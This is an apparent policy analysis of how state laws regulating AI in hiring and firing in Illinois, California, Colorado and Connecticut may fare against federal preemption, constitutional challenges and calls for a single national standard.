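State bans on discrimination have the strongest protection from preemption. Title VII expressly preserves state laws on job discrimination unless they require or permit something Title VII prohibits. The federal agencies' decision to stop pursuing disparate impact therefore doesn't exempt employers from Illinois law.

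The greater risk to state laws is a constitutional challenge, because a court that accepted the Justice Department's objection to disparate impact could apply the same reasoning to them. HB 3773 is easier to challenge than SB 3777 because its AI clause states no defense for job-related tests, which gives employers more reason to adjust results by race.

The main question about duties to disclose is whether a state can compel an employer to speak. Courts have often let governments require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services if the burden is reasonable, but it is less settled how far this extends beyond advertising. A Connecticut notice that names a résumé-ranking program and its data sources is almost purely factual. Arnold & Porter also notes that states can argue their transparency rules are compatible with the FTC's policy.

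Disclosures that require an employer to interpret its own conduct are more vulnerable. California's SB 951 requires employers to report whether technology caused a layoff "in substantial part", and a company that blames the layoff on a lost client may object to putting AI at the top of the notice. SB 947's notice is less of a problem because an employer has to say it relied primarily on software only if it did.

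The federal arguments against state AI laws barely apply to human review requirements. A manager who checks a warehouse picker's score before firing her doesn't change what the software produced, so the FTC's concern about altered outputs doesn't apply. These requirements also regulate an employer's conduct rather than its speech.

The task force could argue that SB 947 burdens interstate commerce, but the act treats local and out-of-state companies alike. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's restrictions on pork sales even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. A rule about dismissing California employees has a much closer connection to the state than those restrictions did.

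Existing federal labor law could also block part of SB 947. The National Labor Relations Act prohibits retaliation for union organizing, and states generally can't add their own penalties for conduct it covers. A company that used a "Union Vulnerability Index" to choose whom to fire could argue that the Act overrides SB 947's ban on predicting and punishing the use of legal rights. The rest of that ban could survive, as could the review requirement, which resembles the minimum labor standards that courts usually let states set.

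### Lawsuits since the laws were signed

Of these laws, only Colorado's SB 26-189 is clearly connected to a pending court challenge, because the order in xAI's suit over the 2024 act also covers SB 26-189. The FTC has criticized SB 26-189 too, but not in a lawsuit.

No one appears to have sued yet to block the new California, Connecticut or Illinois laws, though a recent filing could have escaped notice. SB 947 and Connecticut's notice rules don't bind employers until the second half of 2027, so a court might consider an early challenge premature. HB 3773 is already in force, and an employer sued by a worker could be the first to challenge it, by raising preemption as a defense.

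### Who wants one national rule

The US Chamber of Commerce supported the 2025 moratorium, and the case for uniformity has become stronger as states have passed more laws. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, up more than 50 percent from 2024, according to MultiState figures reported by S&P Global.

Suppose a company with 60 employees hires remote customer-service staff in California, Colorado, Connecticut and Illinois, and uses one program to rank applicants. It has to name the program in Connecticut, explain rejections within 30 days in Colorado, and write a notice in Illinois without clear rules on what to include. California's privacy rules may not apply to it, depending on its revenue. A single federal notice would be cheaper for the company and probably easier for applicants to understand.

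Unions and consumer advocates opposed the June draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, Tech Times reported. Their best argument is that preemption can remove protections without replacing them. Trump's order calls for a national standard but doesn't propose requiring employers to notify applicants, check a score before firing someone or test tools for bias. Federal agencies are also retreating from disparate-impact enforcement, so workers would lose state protection while federal protection weakens.

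State officials' views on federal preemption don't follow party lines. Governor Polis, a Democrat, said when he signed Colorado's 2024 act that he would prefer a national approach, while Governor Lamont, also a Democrat, said in 2026 that states could no longer wait for one. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the 2025 moratorium, and 40 attorneys general from both parties also opposed it.

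The differences between these states' laws make compliance more expensive, but not impossible. None of the four states appears to forbid something that another requires, so the company could send all its applicants one notice with every required item. Congress could reduce the cost further by setting a minimum standard that states can exceed, as it does with the minimum wage. That would protect workers in states without such laws, but it wouldn't give business groups the single rule they want.
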